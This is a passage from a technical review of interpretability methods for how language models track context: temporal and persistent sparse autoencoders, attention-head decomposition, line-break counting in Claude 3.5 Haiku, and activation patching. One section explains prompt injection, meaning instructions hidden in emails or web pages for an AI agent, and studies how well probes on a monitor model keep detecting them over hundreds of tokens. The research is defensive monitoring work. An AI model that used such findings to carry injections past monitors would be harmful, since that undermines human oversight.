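Temporal Feature Analysis keeps the independence assumption for only part of each vector. It treats the vector as the sum of a predicted part, which the context accounts for, and a new part, which the current token adds. (The version of *Priors in Time* for the ICLR 2026 conference calls the method "Temporal SAE", the name that Bhalla and colleagues use for their quite different one.) It works in four steps:

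1. An encoder turns each vector x(t) into a code with one entry for every latent in a dictionary W.
2. An attention layer compares the code at t with the codes at all earlier positions, and mixes those earlier codes into a predicted code u(t).
3. The method subtracts W u(t) from x(t), and an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step encodes the remainder as v(t).
4. The reconstruction is x̂(t) = W( u(t) + v(t) ).

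Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Only v(t) has to be sparse, and only v(t) is assumed to be independent across positions.

The word "predicted" is slightly misleading because the attention layer uses x(t) itself to decide which earlier codes to mix. This makes u(t) closer to the part of x(t) that resembles earlier vectors than to a forecast made before the token arrived.

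*Priors in Time* trained Temporal Feature Analysis and several standard SAEs on a billion vectors from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. All of them reconstructed the vectors about equally well. On web text, for instance, Temporal Feature Analysis and a BatchTopK SAE each explained 79% of the variance.

The predicted part makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length, depending on the kind of text, but it explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the new part. According to the paper, this is because the predicted part captures a slowly changing signal, which contributes much to the average vector and little to the differences between tokens. But some of the predicted part may be a large component that vectors in a layer share regardless of the text, which isn't context.

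### Stories, garden-path sentences and conversations

The tests on stories avoid this problem because they subtract the average first. GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and marked where each event began. The predicted code was much more similar for pairs of tokens from the same event than for pairs from different events. The new code and the latents of standard SAEs showed low similarity in both cases. Clustering a story's tokens by their predicted codes gave groups that roughly matched the events, while clustering them by standard SAE latents tended to group identical words, such as every "and".

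Another test used a Fourier transform to split the model's own vectors into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity structure of the predicted code matched the slow part at 0.75 and the fast part at 0.18. For the new code, the scores were 0.19 for the slow part and 0.75 for the fast part. Standard SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part, so they capture quick changes better but still capture some of the slow ones.

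Some of this smoothness comes from the method, because the predicted code is a mixture of earlier codes, and neighbouring tokens have nearly the same earlier codes. The boundaries between events are more informative, because the mixture changes at the start of a new event only if the current vector resembles the old event's vectors less than before. The vectors therefore differ by event, although in stories with such abrupt changes the words alone could produce much of that difference.

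Garden-path sentences lead the reader to a wrong interpretation at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" turns out to be the verb. *Priors in Time* compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". It averaged the codes within the subject, the verb and the object, then measured how similar these phrases were to each other. The similarities were about the same in both versions for the predicted code, but changed greatly for standard SAEs, and clustering the SAE latents suggested the misleading reading. The paper concludes that the predicted code captures the correct structure of the sentence.

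That conclusion seems too strong. The stable result is compatible with a correct analysis of the sentence but doesn't demonstrate one, because a code that didn't represent the ambiguity at all would also give the same similarities for both versions. When the model processes "man", it has no access to "the boat", so nothing at that position can reflect how the sentence ends. Any link between the two must arise at the later words, where the predicted code is partly made from the code at "man".

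The third test used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chatbot conversations and the chat version of Gemma, although the researchers had trained every autoencoder on the base model. In two-dimensional plots, the predicted code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and arranged them smoothly from early to late. The path of a single conversation was also much straighter in the predicted code, with a twistedness score of about 2.0, compared with 25 to 30 for the new code and the standard SAEs. But most conversations had only one exchange within the 350 tokens, with the user's tokens first, so a code that tracked only position would also separate the two speakers fairly well.

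These results all concern similarity, but one experiment tested whether the predicted code affects the model's output. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma a random walk between neighbouring words, such as "apple car house". After enough steps, the model began to predict words next to the current one, which it could only have learned from the walk. The researchers then replaced part of the vector at the last token with the predicted code's representation of another word. For four of the nine words, the model's predictions shifted to the neighbours of the replacement word. The new code produced this shift for two of those four words, and standard SAEs never did. So the predicted code contains something that affects the model's next-word prediction, at least for some words.

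The method also worked less well in later layers. At layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, the new part often accounted for most of the vector. *Priors in Time* suggests that late layers may discard context that the next prediction doesn't need. This would fit a model that holds context in its middle layers and narrows it down just before the output. However, the two parts compete during training, and in Llama the new part sometimes dominated in the middle layers too, until the researchers changed how they limited its latents. The same instability could explain the result at layer 26.

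### One timescale for every latent

Temporal Feature Analysis divides a vector into two parts in advance, and the Temporal SAE divides its latents into two groups in advance. Persistent SAEs instead learn how long each latent should last. At every token, a standard BatchTopK encoder computes activations a(t), of which about 20 are above zero. Each latent j then updates a state h_j:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

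The decoder reconstructs the model's vector from the state, x̂(t) = W_dec h(t) + b_dec. Training adjusts the persistence coefficient λ_j, which lies between 0 and 0.999, together with the encoder and decoder. It raises λ_j if carrying latent j's state forward helps to reconstruct later vectors, and lowers it otherwise.

With no new activation, the state shrinks to λ^n of its original value after n tokens, so it halves every log 0.5 / log λ tokens.

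| λ | Tokens until half is left | Left after 10 tokens | Left after 350 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 99% | 70% |

Slow latents also take longer to build up. If a latent with λ = 0.9 gets an activation of 10 at every token, its state is 1 at the first token, 1.9 at the second, and doesn't pass 5 until the seventh.

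Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens and reset the state to zero at the start of each. A latent at the maximum λ of 0.999 would still have 77% of its state after 256 tokens, so no training sequence is long enough for such a latent to lose half its state.

Hardly any latents are that slow. In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, and 95% of latents had a λ below roughly 0.44, so they lose more than half of their state in a single token. These figures changed little with different starting values or with training sequences of 32 to 512 tokens. Larger Pythia models had slower latents, with the median λ rising from 0.125 in Pythia-160M, the smallest model tested, to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more capacity for following long contexts.

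λ does not reliably measure how long a feature lasts in the model. A small λ can mean either that the signal fades quickly or that it is so clear in every vector that the encoder can detect it again each time without having to carry it forward. The order of the latents by λ is more trustworthy than the values. When Luo and colleagues sorted the latents into fifths by λ, the groups with larger λ also had longer-lasting signals in the model's vectors, as measured by R_j(τ).

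### What slow and fast latents respond to

The state does little to improve reconstruction. A Persistent SAE explained 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK. The Persistent SAE's decoder can use many more latents at each token, about 560 in Gemma, because old activations remain in the state. When Luo and colleagues limited every decoder to the 20 largest entries, the Persistent SAE did slightly worse, with 69% against 72% in Gemma.

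They call the 1% of latents with the highest λ slow and the 50% with the lowest λ fast. To test how easy each kind is to interpret, they had the language model GPT-4o mini describe a latent from its strongest examples and then use the description to predict where else it would be active. Fast latents scored 0.93 in Pythia and 0.89 in Gemma, while slow ones scored 0.84 and 0.79. Typical fast latents respond to fixed strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the word "function" in JavaScript. The slow ones include latents for cosmology, ethnic conflict and Banach spaces, a topic in mathematics. The test used the activations a(t), not the state, so it shows that slow latents are harder to explain one token at a time, as one would expect of latents for broad subjects.

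Luo and colleagues also checked which kinds of word activate each group of latents. For nouns, for example, they divided the share of a group's activations that fall on nouns by the share of nouns in the whole text, so a value above 1 means the group activates on nouns more often than expected. The fastest fifth of latents activated more often than expected on nouns, and the slowest fifth on punctuation and conjunctions. The result for the slowest fifth agrees with other evidence that transformers store information about the context at punctuation marks.

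### Finding the current subject

To test whether slow latents track the subject, Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU exam questions from different subjects. They then used a probe to identify the current subject at every token from some fraction of the latents. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a token from the right subject higher than a token from another subject. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

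In Gemma, the slowest 0.5% of latents (about 80) gave an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.83 from all 16,384. The same number of latents picked at random from the Persistent SAE, about 80, gave 0.54. Ranking latents by λ worked almost as well as ranking them using subject labels, even though the SAE was trained without labels.

This is a useful way to find latents for the subject of a text, but the AUC doesn't show that Gemma itself tracks the subject. Luo and colleagues ran a comparison that shows why. They averaged the activations of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE over time with the same update formula, without changing its encoder.

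| Latents in Gemma | AUC, 0.5% of latents | AUC, all latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 58% |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 25% |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 9% |
| BatchTopK, averaged with a learned λ for each latent | 0.54 | 0.81 | 73% |
| Persistent SAE | 0.79 | 0.83 | 73% |

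In the last two rows, the 0.5% are the slowest latents. In the other rows, they are chosen at random, and the explained variance is for the original decoder.

Averaging with λ = 0.9 raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.91, the highest value in the table. The language model and its vectors did not change, so the whole gain came from pooling weak evidence about the subject from several tokens. With λ = 0.99 the gain was smaller, presumably because the average also includes vectors from text on the previous subject. Averaging would help in the same way if the model had no memory and each vector reflected only the current word.

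Luo and colleagues conclude from the comparison that it is valuable to learn latents and timescales together. The Persistent SAE combined good reconstruction with a small set of latents that identify the subject, and none of the averaged SAEs did. This is a fair conclusion about the method. But the second row of the comparison matters more than the last for understanding how the model tracks context, because it shows how easily the persistence can come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

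One spliced sequence, made of four sentences from different subjects, leads to the same conclusion. For the activations of the slow latents, the average similarity was 0.17 between tokens from the same subject and 0.14 between tokens from different subjects, a gap of 0.03. For the states computed from those activations, the gap was 0.57. Luo and colleagues infer that each activation records only the current token and that the state accumulates the context. If so, the autoencoder assembled the context in the state. This doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the subject, since latents that learned to rely on a running state have less need to detect the subject again at every token.

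Groups of latents also seem to respond to a text's subject. For each latent, Luo and colleagues found the eight others that became active within 16 tokens of it most often relative to chance. They then followed a 256-token passage with a new document, either on the same subject or on a different one. These partner latents were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The original latent showed a smaller difference, and random latents with similar frequencies and timescales showed none. But a new document on the same subject has similar vocabulary, so this result doesn't require memory of the first passage either.

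### Comparisons between the three methods

In the spliced sequence, the high-level latents of a Temporal SAE had a gap of 0.14 between same-subject and different-subject tokens, about a quarter of the gap for the Persistent SAE's slow states. The Persistent SAE separates subjects better by this measure, but the Temporal SAE's smaller gap is stronger evidence about the model, because a Temporal SAE has no running state that could have produced the gap.

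Temporal Feature Analysis is by far the largest of the three. In Luo and colleagues' version, its attention layer adds about 1.07 billion parameters to the dictionary, while a Persistent SAE adds 16,384, one coefficient per latent. Yet it explained only 62% of the variance in Gemma, compared with 73% for the Persistent SAE, and its new code was harder to interpret. Its combined code had about 3,700 active entries per token, too many to inspect one by one.

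The difference in reconstruction may be due more to the training than to the method. Luo and colleagues trained every autoencoder on about 500 million tokens, which is not much for an attention layer with a billion parameters. *Priors in Time* used twice as many and found that Temporal Feature Analysis matched BatchTopK. Training methods on the same amount of data is a reasonable way to compare them, but it favours the one with fewer parameters.

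### Monitoring for prompt injections

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may not act on it until hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor has to do more than recognise the text when it first appears. Luo and colleagues used this problem as a practical test of slow latents.

The researchers took records of Llama 3.3 70B working as an agent on banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for testing prompt injection attacks. Some records contained an injection and others contained only harmless material. The researchers then ran each record through Gemma 2 2B, which acted as the monitor, and collected its vectors at layer 12.

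They kept only failed attacks, in which the agent never carried out the attacker's goal. Otherwise a probe could have detected an attack from a suspicious bank transfer near the end, even if nothing from the injection had been retained.

They trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted material to tell injections from harmless text, then applied it without retraining up to 350 tokens away. The fast latents and the standard SAEs gave the best results at that last token, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the distance grew. The slow latents started out worse but kept more of the signal.

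Reusing the probe is a sensible test for a monitor, which can't be retrained for every distance. But it can underestimate how much information survives, because the model could still represent the injection 200 tokens later along different directions, which a probe trained at distance 0 would miss. The decline for standard SAEs therefore shows that the original signal is no longer readable in the same form, not that the model has lost the information.

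Luo and colleagues also tested whether the directions they had found affect the monitor's judgement. They cut off each record at some distance after the untrusted material and asked Gemma whether it should be flagged, to be answered with yes or no. For each kind of SAE, they combined the decoder directions of the 128 latents with the largest weights in the probe into one vector v. They scaled v to 10% of the length of the model's vector and added it at the last token of the question, then subtracted it in a second run. With s for the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", the effect is:

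effect = ½ · average of [ s( x + v ) − s( x − v ) ]

If adding v gives a margin of 0.9 and subtracting it gives 0.1, the effect is 0.4. Vectors built from slow latents had the largest and most consistently positive effects at every distance, while those from standard SAEs had small or negative effects.

This is good evidence that the slow latents' directions affect how Gemma answers the question, but weak evidence that Gemma had been using a signal carried over from the injection. The researchers added the vector themselves, and only at the final token, so the effect could be just as large if no signal had survived from the untrusted material. A more direct test would be to remove the signal at the positions in between and see whether the answer changes. Luo and colleagues also point out that they intervened on the monitor, not on the Llama agent, so they can't draw conclusions about what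 caused the agent's actions.

### The autoencoder's memory and the model's

Luo and colleagues think the injection signal lasts in the slow latents partly because the state carries it forward and partly because the same latents become active again later. They note that these later activations can reflect earlier context already in the model's vectors. Only the later activations would be evidence about the model's memory, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the state.

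The text itself can be a third cause of later activations. An agent that has resisted an attack may mention the suspicious instruction or return to the same email. Keeping only failed attacks removes the harmful actions but not these later references to the attack.

The values of λ suggest that the state alone may not carry a signal very far. Luo and colleagues list five slow latents from Gemma as examples, with λ between 0.77 and 0.918. The state of the slowest one halves about every eight tokens, so after 350 tokens without a new activation, less than a trillionth would remain. To keep a tenth over that distance, a latent would need a λ above 0.993. Unless the slowest 1% includes latents much slower than these examples, most of the signal at the longest distances must come from new activations. That would make the result more relevant to the model, provided that those activations don't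 simply come from the words at that point.

At short distances, the autoencoder's own memory clearly matters. In Gemma, 65% to 70% of the state's total size at each token comes from the previous token's state. Averaging may also help at long distances, because if each new vector contains only a faint trace of the injection, a state that pools several of them will make the trace easier to detect. Among the other representations compared, only the fast latents had such pooling, and their states change too quickly for it to help much.

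A high λ is still some evidence that a signal lasts in the model's vectors. Training penalises a state that doesn't match the model's vector, so carrying a signal forward lowers the loss only if later vectors tend to contain that signal too. But this holds only on average over the training texts. On a particular record, the state decays at the same fixed rate whether or not the model has dropped the information. A high λ can also result from training texts that stay on one subject, which favour slow latents even in a model that retains nothing from earlier positions.

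The predicted code in Temporal Feature Analysis raises the same difficulty, since it is a mixture of codes from earlier positions. The difficulty is somewhat less serious here, because the current vector determines which earlier codes are used and could change the mixture as soon as the context changes. Still, similarity between two predicted codes is a different measure from similarity between two of the model's vectors.

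For a working monitor, it doesn't matter where the memory is, as long as the alarm stays on. To show how transformers keep track of context, the experiment would need two changes. The first is to set the state to zero at the end of the untrusted material, so that anything the probe detects afterwards has to come from later vectors. The second is to run the same later text after a harmless version of the email, keeping the later words fixed as Chien and colleagues did. If the probe still succeeded at most of the following tokens, including those where the injection has no bearing on the next word, that would be strong evidence for a standing representation in the model.

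## How attention places the same feature at many positions

A sparse autoencoder can show where a feature is active, but not how it became active there. Only attention can move information between positions, so researchers have also studied the weights of attention heads and traced individual predictions back through those heads.

Suppose a feature for biology has a strength of 4 at the first token of a text and 0 everywhere else, and an attention head copies it without changing its direction. A head that attends evenly to all positions so far writes 4 at the first position, 4/2 = 2 at the second, and then 1.33, 1 and 0.8. If the feature counts as active above 0.9, it is no longer active at the fifth token. A head that gives the first token 90% of its attention writes 3.6 at every later position, however distant.

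Giving one distant token 90% is harder than it sounds. A head computes a score for every position, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. If the first token scores s higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, its share of the attention is:

e^s / ( e^s + n − 1 )

To give the first token 90% of its attention, a head needs to score that token about 3.6 higher than each of the others at the fifth position, and about 9.1 higher at position 1,000. If the lead were still 3.6 at position 1,000, the head would give the first token only 3.5% of its attention and write 0.14.

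The evenly attending head does better on ordinary text, where a subject comes up more than once. If the feature has a strength of 4 at every fourth token, the average stays near 1 while the article is about biology. If the article switches to tax law after 100 tokens, the average drops below 0.9 within 12 tokens.

In both cases, what the head writes at position five comes directly from position one. An unbroken run of activity can therefore result from a separate lookup at each position, and it is still a standing representation.

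### Broad heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small

The first layer is the easiest place to study this, because its input at each position is just the token's embedding plus a vector for the position. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used this to split the attention of heads in GPT-2 Small into two factors. The attention from position t to position j is approximately:

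a(t, j) = pos(j) · content(x_j) / Σ pos(i) · content(x_i), over all i ≤ t

Here pos(j) is the share of attention that position j would get if all the tokens were identical, and content(x_j) is the factor by which the actual token raises or lowers that share. Both also depend on the current position and token. The approximation typically puts about 5% of the attention on different positions than the real head does.

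Some first-layer heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and others attend about equally to the whole text. Gibson concentrated on six heads whose attention falls off slowly with distance and depends little on what the tokens are. For such heads, the denominator in the formula is nearly constant within a text, because it averages over so many tokens that unusual ones hardly matter. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the denominator's variance would be about var(content) · Σ pos(j)². The sum Σ pos(j)² is 1/500 for a head that attends evenly to 500 tokens and 1/5 for one that attends evenly to five, so the denominator's typical deviation is ten times as large for the second head.

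With a constant denominator, a token's contribution to an MLP neuron no longer depends on the other tokens in the text. The six heads together add approximately this to the input of neuron k:

Σ pos(j) · contribution(k, x_j), over all j ≤ t

Gibson calls this a linear summary of the surrounding text. Each word counts for or against a property, and word order matters only through each word's distance from the current token.

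To apply the formula, Gibson ran the model on a single "calibration text" to get typical denominators and computed everything else from the weights. This gives the contribution of every vocabulary token to every first-layer neuron without searching through large amounts of text. The method revealed hundreds of neurons that respond to properties of the surrounding text. Neuron 704, for example, separates Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "whilst" raise its input, while "favor", "center" and "gotten" lower it. The method found this neuron even though it was not active on the calibration text.

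Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated most of their labels from each neuron's top 50 tokens, with instructions to leave out neurons that had too many meaningless tokens. The published list therefore probably makes the neurons look more coherent than they are.

Gibson compared the approximation with the heads' true contribution on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the approximation typically left about 14% of the variance unexplained. It was less accurate on texts with unusual proportions of common words like "the" and "of", and it systematically underestimated the contribution on a passage from the Bible.

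For this comparison, Gibson put the word "the" at each position in turn. That word doesn't indicate dialect or subject, so everything the six heads supplied came from the surrounding text. This is good evidence that the first layer gathers context at every position, as the standing representation account predicts. But this summary of the context lasts only while the relevant words stay within the heads' range, so it is more a record of recent vocabulary than a stored conclusion.

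A summary like this also can't fully explain the context neurons that researchers found by probing. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments. An average over hundreds of tokens would barely change during a ten-word comment, so those neurons presumably receive some other input that marks the comment.

The analysis covers one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and relies on the model adding position vectors to its embeddings. Many newer models instead rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. There, a head might attend more to one word than another at some positions and do the reverse at others, which makes it much harder to separate the effects of position and content.

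### What attention layers write

The inputs to later layers are no longer simple embeddings, so researchers have trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers to see what the heads add to each position. For a fixed attention pattern, an attention layer's output is a sum over heads and source positions. The input to a latent is the same kind of sum, so researchers can measure how much each head and each earlier token contributed to it.

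An SAE trained on the last attention layer of a small two-layer model had a latent that was active when the token "board" was likely to come next because a sequence was repeating. For example, after "motherboard" had appeared once, the latent was active at the next "mother". One induction head accounted for 94% of the variation in the latent's activity. Induction heads attend from a repeated token to the token that followed it last time. Another 585 latents depended mainly on the same head. Of the 586, 450 were active on more than 60% of the repetitions where they should have been, compared with 3 of 500 latents in a control group.

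These latents are active at scattered positions and serve a specific purpose. The same SAE also had a latent that stays active for nearly all of a text about pets. At each new position, the head that contributes most to this latent attends back to words such as "dog", "canine" and "veterinary". A third latent is active for the first part of questions that begin with "Which". Several heads contribute to it, and they mostly attend to the word "Which".

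In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found induction features in SAEs of this kind too, along with features for succession, such as the next item in a series. But they note that the heads supplying such a feature vary from text to text, and that the features don't explain why the heads attended where they did.

### A separate attention pattern for each feature

Jermyn and colleagues prefer a different tool, the multitoken transcoder, because it models where a feature comes from as well as where it ends up. It learns to reproduce what an attention layer does to a whole text, in four steps:

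1. An encoder computes the feature's activation f(j) at every source position j.
2. The transcoder mixes the attention patterns of the layer's heads into one pattern for this feature, A(t, j) = Σ c_h · a_h(t, j), where c_h is the learned weight of head h.
3. It moves the activations to their destinations, g(t) = Σ A(t, j) · f(j), over all j ≤ t.
4. A decoder writes g(t) along the feature's direction at position t.

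In the biology example, f is 4 at the first token and 0 elsewhere. If attention is spread evenly, g is 4, 2, 1.33 and so on at successive tokens. If 90% of the attention goes to the first token, g is 3.6 throughout.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to whatever breaks a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to reverse, with a positive value up to the reversal and a negative value afterwards. So a feature can stay present along a text while its meaning for the current token changes. An ordinary SAE would probably split such a feature into an opposing pair of latents.

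The weights c_h can also be negative. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. If the source activation is equally strong at both tokens, the two contributions cancel, so these features are active only where the text changes. The researchers compare this to edge detection in images but aren't sure what the model uses them for.

A version trained with only one head per feature usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well, and its features were harder to interpret. The model therefore seems to use several heads to move a feature, so studying one head at a time can miss part of the process. These results are preliminary. The transcoder also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain how they form.

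### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs had the same limitation at first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built them with the attention patterns held fixed at their values on the text being analyzed. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, so the contributions to a feature add up. But because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions without explaining why it moved.

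In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, continues with "Sally". The graph shows features at the earlier "Sally" raising the odds of "Sally" in the output. This hardly explains the prediction, because the graph doesn't show why the attention heads attended to that token and not to another. The researchers write that, in many cases, this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

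Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap by splitting up the attention scores. A head's score for attending from position t to position j is a product of the vectors at the two positions. If an SAE expresses each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs. Leaving out the bias and the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, it is:

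score(t, j) = Σ f_i(t) · f_k(j) · ( d_iᵀ W_QK d_k ), over all pairs of features i and k

Here f_i(t) is the strength of feature i at the attending position t, f_k(j) is the strength of feature k at the attended position j, and d_i and d_k are the directions of the two features. The head's matrix W_QK determines how well the features match. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the match is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. This multiplies the weight of position j relative to the other positions by about 20, since e³ is about 20.

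In the Aunt Sally text, these pairs show two steps. When the model processes the first "Sally", a feature for first names matches a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so certain heads attend to "Aunt" and record at "Sally" that this is the name of an aunt. When the model reaches the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names from "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts.

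To get this effect, they had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they kept the attention of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head attends to it instead. So an experiment that blocks a single head can make a lookup seem less important than it is.

Such a lookup needs a feature to be in place beforehand. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, for example, a feature for correct answers is already active at "1945", the content of option B. Some heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and they do so more strongly when the model has to give the letter of an option. The researchers suppressed the feature on the tokens of option B and added it to those of another option, and they report that these experiments supported the mechanism.

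This makes the evidence from recurring features harder to interpret. At "1945", the model can continue with the next option without using the information that the answer is correct. Attention uses the feature later to find the correct answer's position. A feature that is present before any prediction needs it can therefore work like a label for later retrieval. Checking whether the tokens between the answer and the end of the question also contain the information would distinguish such a label from a standing representation.

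Treating attention as fixed hides the most when the attention pattern itself contains the answer. The model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph traces the answer to rather general features at "banana". Kamath and colleagues found that different heads carry these features for each question. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't, and each group turns what it reads there into a different signal. Replacing a feature for yellow with one for red in only these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

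The method explains individual scores better than attention as a whole. A position gets much attention only if it scores higher than the others, so a full explanation also has to cover why the others scored lower, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. The roles that Kamath and colleagues assign to heads apply to one text at a time. Other work has found that a head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset. Examining such differences is one use for HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads that Anthropic's researchers presented on their Transformer Circuits Thread.

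*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) directly studies how attention heads match positions, without using SAE features. It splits the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable parts. A head attends strongly from one position to another when their features line up within one of these parts.

### A count that changes at every token

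A feature for biology or British spelling can keep roughly the same value for a whole passage, but other information changes with every token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings, the model has to predict a line break when the next word doesn't fit. To do this, it needs the number of characters since the last line break, even though its input doesn't include the length of each token.

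The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly. The researchers found ten features in the model's early layers that track the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. Together, the ten features cover the whole range, and those for higher counts are active over wider ranges.

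A feature that covers a range of 20 characters stays active for only four or five tokens of average length, then switches off until the same point on the next line. The model has an up-to-date count throughout the line, but someone who measured how long one such feature stays active would conclude that the model drops the information quickly. The features are better understood as markers along a single curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation.

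Each position has to compute the count for itself, so heads in the first layer make a new estimate at every token, with the last line break as their reference point. At the start of a line, such a head attends only to the line break. After s tokens, it begins to spread its attention over the preceding tokens, up to a maximum of r. Tokens average about four characters, so the output works roughly like this:

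- If all the attention is on the line break, the head writes a count of about 4s characters.
- If none of it is, the current token must be at least s + r tokens into the line, and the head writes about 4(s + r).
- If the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average, the head corrects the estimate up or down.

With s = 4 and r = 8, the head's estimate is about 16 characters near the start of a line and about 48 well into it. This estimate is coarse, but the heads have different values of s and r, so the sum of their outputs is much more precise. The five most important heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variance in the count. Including heads from the second layer, for eleven in all, raises this to 97%. The second-layer heads also use token lengths, and they refine the first layer's estimates.

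The latents that track distance from a full stop or the start of a paragraph may depend on a similar mechanism, with a different reference point.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model also needs the line width, which Gurnee and colleagues found only at the line breaks. There, a separate family of features records how many characters lie between one line break and the previous one. Attention heads called boundary heads then compare this width with the current count.

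The comparison depends on the counts lying on a curve. In a simplified version with two dimensions, let every character correspond to an angle c, so that a count of i lies at the angle ci and a width of k at the angle ck. A boundary head turns the count by a further εc before comparing the two. If both vectors have length one, their product is:

cos( c · (k − i − ε) )

The score is largest when exactly ε characters are left (k − i = ε). With c = 2°, ε = 8 and a width of 50, a count of 42 gives cos 0° = 1, while a count of 12 gives cos 60° = 0.5. If the model represented each number by its size along one direction, the head could only multiply the count by the width, so the score would rise steadily along the line, with no peak near the end. The model's six dimensions allow a sharper peak than two would.

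As the line approaches its limit, a boundary head therefore attends strongly to the line break. A single head's output may be about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but several heads with different values of ε together give an accurate estimate of how many are left. Later features combine this estimate with the length of the word the model is about to predict. In one example, the model has used 42 of the line's 50 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model breaks the line.

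The researchers tested whether the model relies on the count by replacing it in three early layers at the last two tokens of this example. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. Across many texts, removing the directions for the count raised the loss sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly at all elsewhere.

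These results are some of the clearest evidence for a standing representation. In the middle of a line, the model's vectors contain the count even though the next word barely depends on it. The mid-line values may still be useful, because second-layer heads use the estimates at earlier tokens to refine later ones. The width, in contrast, fits retrieval on demand. It stays at the line breaks, and the boundary heads attend to it most when a new line break may be due. So the model uses both methods within a single prediction, keeping a standing representation of the count, which changes at every token, and retrieving the width, which stays the same for a whole line.

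The study does not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, which is harder when their lengths vary. The researchers also disrupted the width measurement by inserting the characters "@@" into ordinary prose. In records of code changes, "@@" often marks a point where the text starts afresh, and some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. The same heads attended to "@@" in the prose, and the model became worse at predicting the next line break. Of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried, most had only a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones common in code, did substantial damage. The damage tended to be greater when the inserted characters drew away more attention. Because these heads measure the width at the line break, a mistake there would presumably affect every later position that retrieves the width.

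## Interventions that test whether context is held everywhere or looked up when needed

A piece of context may be present at many token positions even if the model reads it from only one. To find out which copy a prediction depends on, researchers have to change the vectors at some positions but not others, as in the experiment that replaced Claude's character count at two tokens. The experiments with context-binding latents and prompt injections changed the vector only at the last token, so they don't show which earlier position normally supplies the information.

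### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. It usually needs two texts of the same length that differ in a few words. For the passage about Marie, the other text could be about a man named Marc and end in "him" instead of "her". The experimenter runs the model on Marc's text and saves the vectors, then runs it on Marie's text and replaces the vector at a chosen position and layer with the saved one. The later layers then use the changed vector.

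Researchers often measure the effect with the logit difference, which is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, before the scores become probabilities. Suppose "her" leads "him" by 3 in Marie's text and trails it by 3 in Marc's, a full change of 6. If patching "door", "of" and "the" shrinks the lead from 3 to 1.5, the patch has produced a quarter of that change, so the model gets at least some of its information from those words.

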